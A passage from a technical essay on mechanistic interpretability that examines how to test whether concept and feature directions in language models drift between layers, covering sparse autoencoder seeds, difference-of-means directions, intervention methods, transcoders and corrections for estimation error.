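The same procedure could adapt a layer 7 SAE to layer 8. The text would be easy to control, because the same tokens provide activations at both layers. The main danger is that fine-tuning could hide drift. Suppose a feature's direction changes from d to 0.8d + 0.6u, a turn of 37°, but a short training run moves the latent only halfway, to 0.9d + 0.3u. The SAE would then show a turn of 18°.

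Longer training wouldn't help when the data don't determine a feature's direction, as when two features are always active together, because fine-tuning can keep the directions it started with. A cosine near 1 would then reflect the inherited weights rather than stability in the model.

Fine-tuning can also exaggerate drift. If layer 8 no longer contains a feature, training may reuse that feature's latent for an unrelated one. The latent keeps its index, but its direction changes completely. Checking whether the latent still fires on the same tokens would catch many such cases.

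Bricken and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model's whole representation could rotate without any important difference in how the model works. Reporting cosines before and after alignment would help here too.

Two more training runs would make the layer comparison easier to interpret. One would continue training the layer 7 SAE on layer 7 for as long as the fine-tuned SAE trains on layer 8, to measure how far latents move without a change of layer. The other would train the fine-tuned SAE on layer 7 again. Suppose a latent's cosine with its original direction is 0.85 after training on layer 8, 0.98 after extra training on layer 7, and 0.97 after the return to layer 7. The change of layer would then explain the turn well. If the cosine instead stays at 0.85 after the return, layer 7 is compatible with both directions, and the turn during training on layer 8 is not evidence of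 drift.

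## Measuring directions from labelled examples

Researchers can estimate a concept's direction without training a dictionary. They collect texts that express the concept and similar texts that don't, run both sets through the model, and average each set's activations at a layer. If the averages are h̄₊ and h̄₋, the difference-of-means direction is

u = (h̄₊ − h̄₋) / ‖h̄₊ − h̄₋‖

This calculation has no random seed, dictionary size or sparsity penalty, so it avoids seed differences, feature splitting and shrinkage. The subtraction also cancels any mean that all activations share. The result still depends on the choice of texts, token position and inner product, the last of which affects every cosine.

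A trained classifier also gives a direction, but that direction is less suited to tracking where a concept lies. Linear discriminant analysis, for example, multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix. The covariance changes from layer to layer, so the classifier's direction can turn even when the difference of means doesn't. Classifiers can still be better at recognizing a concept. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, logistic regression ranked held-out texts correctly 99.8% of the time, compared with 96.5% for the difference of means.

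### Seventeen concepts in 29 models

Independent researcher James Henry wrote *Geometric Evolution Maps* alone and revised it heavily in August 2026. He studied 17 concepts, such as urgency, negation and sarcasm, in 29 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. He used about 250 pairs of passages per concept, all written by language models. One passage in each pair was meant to express the concept, and the other covered the same topic without it. Henry recorded the activation at the last token of each passage.

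Henry split each model's layers into segments using a separation score, S, which is the distance between the two averages divided by the typical spread within each set. A segment runs from one low point of S to the next, with a peak in between. He had introduced this method in an earlier paper, *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026). Concepts had an average of 2.21 segments per model.

The entry-exit cosine compares the direction at a segment's first layer with the direction at its last. The mean over all 493 combinations of concept and model was 0.285, and 91.5% of them were below 0.5. Model averages ranged from 0.10 for GPT-2 to 0.49 for Qwen2.5-3B. Henry takes the absolute value of every cosine, so a complete reversal counts as no change, and some directions may have turned further than these figures show.

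### How much of the turn could be noise

To measure estimation error, Henry split each concept's pairs in half, estimated the direction from each half at the same layer, and compared the two. This split-half agreement, a replication level for labelled directions, averaged 0.970 across seven models, far above 0.285. Henry concludes that the turn is a property of the representation, not of the estimator.

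But Henry measured the 0.970 at the layer where S peaks and the signal is strongest, while the entry-exit cosine uses the segment's first layer, where the estimate is noisier. He concedes that because of this mismatch, the gap between 0.285 and 0.970 somewhat overstates the evidence for rotation. The estimate is often noisier at the exit layer too, because every segment except a model's deepest one also ends at a low point of S.

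A rough calculation shows how much noise it would take to explain the result. Suppose an estimate from n pairs equals the true difference plus an error whose squared length averages c/n times that of the true difference. Two independent estimates then have an expected cosine of about

1/(1 + c/n)

Henry fits the same formula to his data. Each half contained about 125 pairs, so the agreement of 0.970 between the halves implies that c is about 3.9. Two estimates from 250 pairs each would have an agreement of 0.985.

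c is roughly proportional to 1/S². If S at both ends of a segment were a tenth of its peak, c would be 390 there, and a direction that never moved would have an expected entry-exit cosine of 0.39. For that cosine to fall to 0.285, S at both ends would have to be about a thirteenth of its peak. Noise alone therefore probably doesn't explain the average, but it could explain much of the apparent turn for concepts that the model barely separates at the edge of a segment.

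This calculation may overstate the effect of noise, because Henry used the same passages at both layers. The skip connection carries some of their accidental differences forward, which makes the two estimates more alike. Estimating the entry direction from one half of the pairs and the exit direction from the other would prevent this. Henry says his stored data would be enough to measure split-half agreement at the entry layer, but he hasn't done so.

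Agreement also varies between models, and for Gemma 2 2B it peaked at only 0.760. A classifier could still recognize the concepts almost perfectly, so the model did represent them, but 250 pairs were too few to estimate the difference of means accurately. Henry estimates that this model needs about 15 times as many pairs as GPT-2 for the same stability.

### What the revised version took back

The entry-exit cosine also depends on where the segments begin and end. Longer segments give directions more layers in which to turn, and segment length and cosine had a correlation of −0.53. Henry used his software's default settings to find the segments and didn't test others. Weighting every segment equally also changes the mean cosine from 0.285 to 0.342.

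The largest change over a single layer depends much less on segment length (correlation −0.07). The cosine between neighbouring layers at that step averaged 0.62, a turn of about 52°. This is better evidence of a large turn than the entry-exit cosine, although the noise at these layers is again unknown.

The first version of the paper also claimed that a concept's direction settles at the end of a segment, and that the next layer is therefore a particularly good place to use it. Henry tested this by subtracting the component along the concept's direction from the activations at chosen layers and measuring how much this reduced the concept's separation at the model's final layer. Subtracting it just after each segment worked better than subtracting it at the segment's peak in 69.2% of cases. But the layer after a segment is nearly always deeper than the peak, and changes at deeper layers leave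 the model fewer layers in which to restore the concept.

Henry's original control for depth could not rule this explanation out, because it changed only one layer, usually early in the model, while the main method changed an average of 2.57 layers and reached much deeper. When he reran that control, the layers after the segments still won 94.5% of comparisons. After he matched both the number of layers and their depth, the win rate fell to 53.3%, which is indistinguishable from chance.

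This control concerns where to intervene, so it doesn't change the measured rotation. But it removes most of the support for a special layer at which directions settle. The cosine between the directions at a segment's last layer and the next layer averaged 0.828, which is still a turn of 34°. The average in version 1 was 0.942, partly because it included segments that end at the final layer, where the method compares a direction with itself.

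Henry also withdrew several other claims from version 1:

- Directions stay stable through the rest of the model once they have settled. He had measured only one further layer.
- Models with two different attention designs give different results. The difference disappeared when he added models and repeated some measurements.
- Models in Meta's OPT family rotate concepts less than others. They rotate them slightly more than average.
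- The method finds the end of a segment by detecting when rotation slows down. The software never used such a rule.

The revision describes its mistakes with unusual openness. But so many reversals within three months are a good reason to wait for independent replication before relying on the exact size of the turn.

### Directions in other studies

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* gives some independent evidence that directions turn between layers. Its steering directions for risk-taking are mostly differences of means, taken from four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The absolute cosine between a direction and its counterpart two layers away was about 0.5. At eight layers apart, it was near the level for random directions, with one exception.

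If every layer turns a direction towards a new, unrelated one, the cosines multiply. A cosine of 0.5 over two layers then implies 0.71 per layer and 0.06 over eight layers, which fits the reported decline. Henry's average cosine for neighbouring layers within a segment was almost the same, at about 0.70. The match may be a coincidence, because the two studies used different concepts and mostly different models. Still, both found much faster turning than Oskin, who measured a cosine of 0.87 per layer in small models. Neither comparison with random directions nor agreement between studies can show how much of the turn is estimation error.

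### When the mixture changes and the features don't

A labelled concept may consist of several features, and the difference of means weights each one by how much it differs between the two sets of texts. If these differences change with depth, the combined direction changes even when every feature keeps its own direction.

Suppose that passages labelled as urgent differ from the others in two features with perpendicular directions of length 1. One feature, f₁, represents urgent wording such as "immediately". The other, f₂, represents a situation with a deadline. An early layer represents only the wording, so the difference of means is f₁. Later blocks work out the situation and add f₂, whose average difference is 3.3 times as large. The difference of means is now

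f₁ + 3.3f₂

Its cosine with f₁ is 1/√(1 + 3.3²) = 0.29, an angle of 73°. This is as large as the average turn in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, yet neither feature has changed direction and f₁ is as strong as before. Split-half agreement wouldn't reveal the problem, because each half of the passages contains about the same mixture, so agreement could be close to 1 at both layers.

Better labels can help when the features occur separately. A researcher could write pairs that differ only in urgent wording and others that differ only in whether there is a deadline, then follow each direction across layers. If each direction has a cosine near 1 between layers while the combined direction turns by 73°, the mixture has changed and the features haven't drifted. If the direction for wording also turns, that feature may have drifted, or "urgent wording" may itself be a mixture.

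Some evidence suggests that Henry's concepts are mixtures. In most of the models he discusses, the differences within pairs spread over an effective 3 to 14 dimensions, and in Gemma 2 over 20 to 78. Some of this spread must come from differences unrelated to the concept. He also compared each concept's direction in Gemma 2 2B with the decoder directions of an SAE. The best matches had cosines of 0.51 to 0.84, so a single latent accounted for 26% to 71% of the direction's squared length. Noisy estimates for this model lower these figures, but the figures still give little reason to equate a labelled concept with one latent.

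A single label can also cover different kinds of example. When people checked the passages, they found that many of those labelled neutral for moral valence, deception and causation expressed the opposite of the concept. A difference of means then measures the contrast between a concept and its opposite, which may involve different features from the contrast between its presence and absence.

A changing mixture can also hide drift. Suppose two equally strong features lie 45° on either side of their average direction at one layer and 20° on either side at the next. Each feature has turned by 25°, but their average direction has not changed.

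### True statements under honest and lying prompts

A changing mixture may explain a result from Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*. They asked models to judge true and false statements, with an instruction either to be honest or to lie. For each instruction, they calculated the difference of means between true and false statements. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions were nearly parallel once the model had separated true statements from false ones, but became perpendicular in later layers and then nearly opposite.

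Yang and colleagues interpret this as the model retrieving a fact and then rotating its representation to follow the instruction, but two fixed features would produce the same pattern. The cosines compare two kinds of prompt at the same layer, so they don't directly measure drift between layers.

Let t be the direction for "this statement is true" and a the direction for "answer True", with t and a perpendicular and of length 1. An honest model gives the answer True to true statements, while a lying model gives it to false ones. If α and β are the strengths of the two features, the differences of means are

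- αt + βa for honest prompts
- αt − βa for lying prompts

The cosine between them is (α² − β²)/(α² + β²). Before the model has prepared an answer, β is 0 and the cosine is 1. The cosine falls to 0 when the features are equally strong, and to −0.8 when the answer feature is three times as strong as the truth feature. The directions appear to rotate apart even though t and a stay fixed.

The same change would look like drift to anyone who followed only the honest prompts. The direction would rotate by 72° (a cosine of 0.32), from t to a direction proportional to t + 3a.

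Measuring later activations along the early truth direction t could help decide between the two explanations. If t persists, true statements should still score higher than false ones along it, even when the model is lying. If the model has reversed its representation of truth, they should score lower. If t overlaps with the answer direction a, the researcher would need to estimate a separately and account for it, for example by asking for some answers in a reversed format, where "False" means that the statement is true.

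### What whole activations and latents can miss

High cosine similarity between whole activations is weak evidence that individual concept directions stay the same, because a concept direction can turn sharply while the whole activation barely changes. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) reports cosines above 0.95 between whole activations at neighbouring late layers, and calls such layers idle. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 0.2 and everything else adds up to a perpendicular vector of length 1. If the concept's vector turns by 90° to a direction perpendicular to both, and the rest stays fixed, the cosine between the whole activations is 1/1.04, or about 0.96.

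The activations of SAE latents can have the opposite problem and exaggerate a small change. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks. He then passed activations from before and after fine-tuning through the same public SAEs, whose weights he left unchanged. The largest differences came from MultiNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another:

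| Layer | Cosine between whole activations | Cosine between latent activations |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.996 | 0.874 |
| 13 | 0.992 | 0.830 |
| 22 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

These figures compare the same layer before and after training, so they don't directly measure drift between layers. Chopra argues that the apparent stability of the whole activations hides a large change in meaning. Because the SAEs were frozen, any change in their latents must come from a change in the activations, but the latent cosine doesn't necessarily measure the size of that change.

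Much of the gap could come from a mean shared by all activations. Chopra's cosines between whole activations include this mean, while an SAE subtracts a bias before encoding. Suppose the mean is 3.2 times as long as the rest of the activation and perpendicular to it. If fine-tuning leaves the mean unchanged and the rest has a cosine of 0.557 with its earlier value, the cosine between whole activations is still 0.96. The two columns for layer 22 could therefore measure the same change, one with the mean and one without it.

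Sparse coding can widen the gap further. The SAEs used JumpReLU, so a latent with a threshold of 1 falls from 1.05 to 0 when its input drops from 1.05 to 0.95. One latent can also replace a similar one. If a latent switches off and another with a decoder cosine of 0.9 switches on at the same strength, the cosine between the pair's activations before and after the switch is 0, but the cosine between the vectors they contribute is still 0.9.

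A useful control would subtract the mean before comparing whole activations. It would also add random changes of the same size as those from fine-tuning to the original activations, then pass the results through the SAE. If the latent cosine fell as far as it did after fine-tuning, the fall would reflect the SAE's sensitivity to any change rather than which features the training altered.

The same caution applies between layers, where a small change can push a latent below its threshold or cause a similar latent to activate instead.

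## Testing by intervention whether a feature is passed on or computed again

To find out where a later feature comes from, researchers have to work out which blocks wrote it, then change the activations and see how those blocks respond. The cosine between the feature's directions at two layers isn't enough. If one block erases a feature and another writes it again along the same direction, the cosine is 1 even though the original copy never reached the later layer. The cosine can also be low when the original feature is still present, because d + 0.75u contains all of d.

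### Splitting a latent's input by origin

The first step has an exact answer. Let h₅ and h₂₀ be the residual stream after layers 5 and 20, and let oₖ be the output of each attention block and MLP in between. Every block adds its output to the stream, so

h₂₀ = h₅ + Σ oₖ

An SAE latent at layer 20 with encoder direction e and bias b has this input before its activation function:

e·h₂₀ + b = e·h₅ + Σ e·oₖ + b

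The term e·h₅ is the relayed part, and each e·oₖ is the part that one later block wrote.

In the running example, the stream contains d at layer 5, and an MLP at, say, layer 12 adds 0.75u. Suppose the latent's encoder points along the sum, so that e = 0.8d + 0.6u. The latent's input is then 1.25, with 0.8 from d and 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 from u. The relayed part is 64% of the input and the newly written part is 36%. The relayed share equals the square of the cosine between the two layers' directions, 0.8² = 0.64.

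These shares depend on the latent's encoder. An encoder along d would read nothing from u, so the latent's input would be 100% relayed even if its decoder pointed along d + 0.75u. Replacing e with the decoder direction gives the shares for the direction itself.

The relayed part includes everything at layer 5 that the encoder picks up, not just d. A feature that an attention head copies from another token counts as newly written, even if no block computed it again.

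### Three ways to intervene

The split shows that the MLP at layer 12 wrote u, but not why. The MLP may have read d, or it may have read something else that was present on the same tokens. (The crosscoder that Lindsey and colleagues trained on an MLP's input and output left this open too.) Three interventions help:

- **Free removal:** subtract d from the stream at layer 5, let the later blocks respond, and record the latent's input at layer 20.
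- **Frozen removal:** run the model unchanged and store the output of every later block. Then subtract d at layer 5 and use the stored outputs in place of new ones.
- **Write blocking:** leave layer 5 alone, and remove whatever the later blocks add along e.

Given the split, frozen removal must leave an input of 0.45 and write blocking must leave 0.8, so only free removal provides new information about the latent. If the MLP reads d, it stops writing u and the input falls to 0; otherwise the input stays at 0.45.

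*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) similarly notes that when its experiments hold attention patterns fixed, a direct link between two latents is almost certain to pass the test, so the informative results are the effects that run through further latents.

Write blocking is still useful for studying what happens after layer 20. If blocking the writes doesn't change the model's predictions, the relayed part of the feature was enough to produce them.

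A researcher shouldn't combine free removal with subtracting u at layer 12. If the MLP reads d, free removal has already stopped it from writing u, so also subtracting 0.75u would lower the latent's input to −0.45. Ameisen and colleagues warn of the same double counting when researchers add a feature's vectors at several layers during one run.

The table gives the share of the latent's input that remains after each intervention. Except in the pure relay case, the assumed input is 64% relayed and 36% newly written.

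| Process | Free removal | Frozen removal | Write blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Amplification | 0% | 36% | 64% |
| Recomputation | 36% | 36% | 64% |
| Lookalike | 36% | 36% | 64% |

Amplification here means that a later block reads the feature and writes more in response, either along d or a new direction such as u. If free removal leaves between 0% and 36%, the block depends only partly on d.

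Recomputation and a lookalike give identical results because in both cases the later block gets its information from a source other than d. To tell them apart, we need inputs on which the two features' meanings differ. Suppose the earlier latent responds to words about uniqueness in general, but the later block may be writing a feature for the word "special". On a sentence that contains "unique" but not "special", a block that recomputes the general feature will still write its 36%, while a block that detects "special" will write nothing.

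### How normalization complicates the accounting

The split is exact for the residual stream, but transformer blocks take a normalized copy of it as input. Removing one feature reduces the stream's norm, so the remaining components are larger after normalization.

Suppose the rest of the stream at layer 20 has length 3 and is perpendicular to d and u. The full length is √(9 + 1 + 0.5625) = 3.25. Without d it is 3.09, so every remaining component grows by about 5% after normalization. Unrelated latents that read the normalized stream may then become more active, even though no block has responded to the loss of d. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) attributes part of the apparent recovery after an ablation (removing part of a model's computation) to this kind of rescaling. Researchers can avoid this rescaling by still dividing by the original length, as Ameisen and colleagues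 do when they trace how latents affect one another.

Normalization also makes it useful for the model to amplify features. The residual stream grows with depth (exponentially in many models, as Ameisen and colleagues note), so a feature that keeps its original strength becomes weaker in the normalized input to later blocks. If the stream doubles in length, some block has to add another copy of d to keep the feature equally strong in that input. The split then counts 50% of the feature as newly written even though its direction never changed, so the share of new writing doesn't measure drift.

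Ameisen and colleagues used transcoders, sparse networks that predict an MLP's output from its input, to find an example of amplification. They gave an 18-layer model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which it should complete with "Denmark". With a separate transcoder for each layer, they traced a path through seven Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. Matching latents by similarity could easily make this chain look like simple relay.

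### Feature flow graphs

Laptev and colleagues combined similarity with intervention in Gemma 2 2B. For each latent in a layer's residual stream, they looked for the most similar decoder direction in three places: the stream before the layer (with cosine R), the attention block's output (A) and the MLP's output (M). They interpret the cosines as follows:

| R | A and M | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
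| High | Both low | The layer passed the feature on |
| High | At least one high | A block processed the feature |
| Low | At least one high | A block created the feature |
| Low | Both low | Unexplained |

Linking these matches from layer to layer gives a feature flow graph. One graph follows a particle physics latent, which had an R of 0.48 and an M of 0.79 at layer 17. Laptev and colleagues suggest that the MLP there added gauge theory to an existing particle physics feature. If the two matched directions are perpendicular, roughly 23% of the latent's squared length lies along the old direction and 62% along the MLP's.

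At layer 7, R was only 0.3 and M was 0.82. Laptev and colleagues also classify this feature as processed, but it would count as newly created if the cut-off for R were slightly higher. These cosines compare dictionary directions and don't show what the MLP wrote on a particular token.

To test the matches, Laptev and colleagues removed the matched latents' contributions at layers 6, 12 and 18 and checked whether the target latent switched off. Removing the most similar latent worked much better than removing a random one of the five most similar, so cosine similarity gives some information about causal links between latents.

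When a target had matches in both the stream and a block, removing only the stream's match often switched off the block's match too. This fits the table's prediction for amplification, since the block seems to need the earlier feature. In most cases, though, Laptev and colleagues had to remove all the matches to switch off the target. Even with all the matches removed, many targets stayed active, which they take as a sign that their method misses some causes.

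Some of those causes may lie at other tokens. The intervention removed each latent only at the token under study, so attention could bring the same information back from elsewhere in the text.

The SAEs were JumpReLU SAEs, so a latent could also switch off while part of its input remained. If the latent in the running example had a threshold of 0.5, removing d would lower its input from 1.25 to 0.45 and switch it off. The test would count this as a success with a 100% change in activation, although the MLP had recomputed 36% of the input independently. Measuring the input before the threshold is applied would show the part that remained.

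After removing an MLP latent, Laptev and colleagues occasionally found that the target had gained a match in the attention block of the same layer. The removal can't have caused this, because attention runs before the MLP in that layer, so the result suggests some noise in the measurements. They attribute these cases to sporadic behaviour in the model.

A flow graph can also link a latent to a similar one that represents a different feature. Earlier work had found that strongly amplifying a layer 12 latent for London made Gemma write about fashion and exhibitions. Laptev and colleagues traced the latent back to fashion-related latents in earlier layers and concluded that its meaning came from them. The steering result makes this plausible, but the chain may have switched to a different feature at some step. A useful test would be to remove the fashion latents from the model's activations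 on text about London that never mentions fashion. If those latents aren't active on such text, they can't be activating the London latent there.

### Blocks that erase what others wrote

*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) reports erasure in a 4-layer transformer, where certain attention heads consistently removed the output of earlier heads.

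Erasure can make the exact split misleading. Suppose a block writes d at layer 5, a head at layer 8 reads it and writes −d, and an MLP at layer 12 computes the feature again and writes d. The contributions to a later latent that reads d are 1, −1 and 1. The split therefore gives a relayed part of 1 and a net contribution of zero from later blocks, so the feature appears to have persisted from layer 5.

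Frozen removal makes the same mistake. Without the original d, the stored outputs −d and d cancel, and the latent's input falls to 0, as it would under relay. Free removal gives the right answer. The head has nothing left to erase and the MLP still writes d, so the input stays at 1. Measuring the stream at every layer would also reveal the problem, because the feature is missing between layers 8 and 12.

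Janiak and colleagues show that the same problem affects direct logit attribution, a common method for estimating how much each block's output contributes to the scores for the next token. If a later head erases a block's output, the method still assigns that block an effect that never reaches the prediction.

They propose a measure of erasure called the projection ratio. For an output w and a later stream h, one simple quantity of this kind is

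h·w / ‖w‖²

The ratio is 1 if w is still fully present and nothing else lies along it, and 0 if nothing along w remains. A drift study could track both this ratio and the cosine for each feature. The ratio distinguishes adding a component from cancelling one, as the dot product with d does for a crosscoder's decoder vectors.

### Blocks that compensate for a removal

Free removal has its own problem, because later blocks may respond by doing something they don't normally do. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another attention layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and would be an obvious reason for a model to learn backups.

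Compensation can look like independent recomputation. Suppose a feature reaches layer 20 entirely by relay, and a later backup block writes nothing in the unchanged model but writes 0.6d when d is missing. After free removal, 60% of the latent's input remains, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the later block normally computes most of the feature.

The stored outputs don't include the backup, so frozen removal leaves 0% instead of 60%, which exposes the error. When recomputation is the only process at work, the two removals give the same result. If more remains after free removal than after frozen removal, some later block changed its behaviour in response to the removal.

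The response may also come from a later block that stops erasing what an earlier one wrote. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* calls this anti-erasure. Suppose an early block writes x and a later one writes −0.7x in response, leaving 0.3x. Removing the early block's x leaves the later block with nothing to erase, so the total falls by only 0.3x instead of x. The model seems to have repaired 70% of the damage, although no backup wrote anything.

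McGrath and colleagues also found that late MLPs reduce the score of the most likely next token. If a removal makes that token less likely, the MLPs may suppress it less, which again looks like repair. Measuring the latent's input instead of the model's prediction avoids this complication.

How much compensation to expect for a single feature is unclear. McGrath and colleagues ablated whole attention layers, a much larger change than removing one direction. They also found that ablating a layer usually affected only a few later layers.

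### Cross-layer transcoders

Testing every block for every feature would take a lot of work, so Ameisen and colleagues approximate the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Let xˡ be the stream at layer l and ŷˡ the reconstruction of the MLP's output there. Then

aˡ = JumpReLU(W_encˡ xˡ)

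ŷˡ = Σ W_dec^(k→l) aᵏ, summed over all layers k up to l

A crosscoder needs a decoder vector at every layer where a feature is present, even if the skip connection only carries it there, while a cross-layer transcoder needs one only where an MLP writes something. If a transcoder latent has decoder vector d at layer 5 and 0.75u at layer 12, its direction in the residual stream is d until layer 12 and d + 0.75u afterwards. Adding up the latent's decoder vectors therefore estimates its drift, but leaves out anything that attention blocks add or erase.

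But the transcoder can merge separate computations. Its sparsity penalty depends on the length of a latent's concatenated decoder vectors. In the example, this is √(1² + 0.75²) = 1.25 for one latent, compared with a total of 1.75 for two. (The penalty also passes these lengths through a tanh function, which levels off, but it is still smaller for one latent than for two.) Training therefore favours a single latent whenever d and u occur together, even if the MLP at layer 12 never reads d, so a decoder vector at a later layer isn't evidence of amplification.

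*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a small model that computes logical functions by a known method. The transcoders replaced multi-step chains with sums of single steps, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge a related case, in which the cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain of Copenhagen latents to latents at layer 1. This made the result easier to read, but it hid the mutual reinforcement between Copenhagen and Denmark latents that the separate transcoders had shown.

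Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured how far latents write into later layers in two public cross-layer transcoders, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. With wˡ for a latent's decoder vector at layer l, their ratio is

Σ ‖wˡ‖² over later layers / Σ ‖wˡ‖² over all layers

The ratio was generally above 0.8 for latents that didn't resemble any single MLP neuron. In late layers, a distinct group of latents that did resemble a neuron had ratios around 0.5. The correlation between the ratio and resemblance to a neuron ranged from −0.59 to −0.93.

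A high ratio doesn't imply drift. If five MLPs each write the same vector d, the ratio is 0.8, though the direction never changes. In the running example, the direction turns by 37°, but the ratio is only 0.5625/1.5625 = 0.36. In Gemma, which has 26 layers, a latent that wrote equally to every layer available to it would have a ratio of 0.96 if it read layer 0 and 0.88 if it read layer 18. Values above 0.8 may therefore be weak evidence of what any particular latent does.

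Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect that these connections to later layers don't reflect how the model works. Part of their evidence comes from ordinary transcoders, which cover one MLP each. They measured the cosine between the Jacobian of an MLP in Gemma 3 4B and that of its transcoder. It was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder and for the neuron-like latents alone, but only 0.05 for the remaining latents. They call their conclusion about cross-layer transcoders preliminary, which seems right, since they didn't test the connections by intervention.

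They also retrained ordinary transcoders with a second seed. In a transcoder with about a million latents, only about 22,000 had a match in the other run with cosine similarity above 0.7 for both encoder and decoder. Researchers who use transcoders to study drift need to check whether latents replicate across seeds, just as they would with SAEs.

### Errors in the replacement model

When the evidence comes from a transcoder, the intervention must be done in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues removed latents one at a time and measured the effects on later latents. The rank correlation between these effects and the influence the transcoder predicted averaged 0.72 over 20 prompts. This supports using transcoders to choose which links to test.

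The predictions are less reliable over many layers. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and in a version built from the transcoder, then compared the effects. After one layer, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, an angle of about 37°, which is as large as the drift in the running example. The errors grew with each further layer, so a study of drift between layers 5 and 20 would have to rely on the least accurate predictions.

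The transcoder also fails to reconstruct part of each MLP's output. Ameisen and colleagues add this error back as a fixed term, so that the activations match the original model's on the prompt under study. But the error term has no inputs, so if a latent gets much of its input from that term, the transcoder can't show whether an MLP amplified an earlier feature or computed a new one.

### Removing the wrong amount

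An inaccurate estimate of d can make relay look like recomputation. Suppose the estimated direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the true one. Subtracting the component along the estimate leaves 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the feature's strength along d. A latent that reads d will then keep 36% of its input after both free and frozen removal, as the table predicts for recomputation. Write blocking reveals the error because it leaves the input at 100%, not the 64% expected if the remaining 36% had been recomputed. It would also help to remove d from the layer 5 stream and measure what is left with an independently estimated direction.

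Removing too much causes the opposite error. Ameisen and colleagues often found that setting a latent's activation to zero wasn't enough to change the model's predictions noticeably, and they had to multiply it by a negative number instead. In the running example, reversing d turns the stream into −d + 0.75u if the MLP keeps writing u. The latent's input becomes −0.8 + 0.45 = −0.35, so it switches off, even though the MLP still supplies the same 0.45 independently of d. Reversal can show that a feature influences a latent, but it can't measure how much of the latent's input was relayed.

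Even a removal of the right size can produce activations that never occur in normal text, and later blocks may respond to them unusually. A safer method is to replace the feature's strength with its value from a similar text that lacks the feature. For "special", that could be the same sentence with "ordinary" in its place. The researcher would change only the component along d, at every token where the feature is present. The edited activation may still be unusual, because the other features continue to indicate "special" while d doesn't. Repeating the test with several replacement texts would show how much the outcome depends on the choice of text.

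Ameisen and colleagues hold attention patterns fixed, which also prevents the removal of d from changing where heads attend. If d determines which token a head reads, removing d should change what the head copies, but with fixed patterns the head keeps copying from the same token. A researcher could then mistake a feature that depends on d for one that the model recomputes independently. Running free removal with and without fixed attention patterns would show whether this matters for a given feature.

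## A worked test of a drift claim

Suppose a researcher finds a latent at layer 8 of a language model that fires on units of measurement, such as "kilometres", and a latent at layer 9 that fires on nearly the same tokens. Their decoder directions have a cosine of 0.60, or an angle of 53°, and the researcher claims that the feature drifted. Retraining the SAEs with new seeds gives replication levels of 0.80 at layer 8 and 0.70 at layer 9. These numbers are illustrative.

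The test below combines controls from separate studies. It isn't an established standard, and nobody seems to have published a complete protocol for measuring drift between layers.

### Correcting for estimation error

Random errors in two measurements lower the correlation between them, an effect called attenuation. Charles Spearman published a correction for it in 1904. According to *Charles Spearman* (Revelle, 2014), he used the correction to argue that simple mental tests had correlated weakly with more complex performance mainly because the measurements were poor.

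The same reasoning lies behind the earlier rough correction for matched latents, which treats each SAE's estimate as the true direction, of length 1, plus an independent error that favours no direction on average. If the error's squared length averages v, the estimate's squared length averages 1 + v. Two estimates from the same layer have an average dot product of 1, so the replication level is about

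R = 1/(1 + v)

A level of 0.80 at layer 8 therefore implies v = 0.25, and 0.70 at layer 9 implies v = 0.43. For estimates from different layers, the average dot product is c, the cosine between the true directions. The expected cosine between the estimates is

c / √((1 + v₈)(1 + v₉)) = c √(R₈R₉)

Without drift, c is 1 and the expected cosine is √(0.80 × 0.70) = 0.75. Estimation error alone would put the two directions 41° apart. Dividing the observed 0.60 by 0.75 gives a corrected cosine of 0.80, so the estimated drift is 37° instead of 53°.

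This estimate is sensitive to the replication levels. If the true levels are both 0.05 higher, the angle is 41°, and if both are 0.05 lower, it is 31°. The correction can be much less stable when measurements are poor. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* simulated psychological tests with a true correlation of 0.80, and the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72. A true cosine can't exceed 1. Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, recommends reporting corrected values above 1 as 1.0, but a drift study should also report the uncapped value, because a figure well above 1 may mean that the two layers' errors aren't independent.

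Schumacker also relays a warning that corrected correlations aren't suited to hypothesis tests, so the researcher should test the raw cosine of 0.60 against the 0.75 expected without drift. For a similar problem, *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) counts a direction as turned if the observed cosine is more than two standard deviations below the cosine between two estimates of the same direction. If cosines between retrained SAEs have a standard deviation of 0.04, the cut-off is 0.67, and 0.60 counts as a detection. The test would usually miss a true turn of less than about 27°.

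More seeds would make the test more precise. With five SAEs per layer, the researcher has 25 cosines between layers and 10 within each layer. *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes*, a study of yeast, similarly uses every pairing of repeated measurements in its correction, so the result doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of pairs. Averaging the five directions at each layer would also reduce the errors themselves. The average of k estimates has a replication level of

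kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

which is 0.95 at layer 8 and 0.92 at layer 9 for k = 5. The expected cosine without drift rises to 0.94, and the observed cosine should rise to about 0.75. The raw angle would then be 41°, which needs only a small correction to reach 37°. Running more text through the original two SAEs wouldn't help, because their directions would stay the same.

### Where the correction goes wrong

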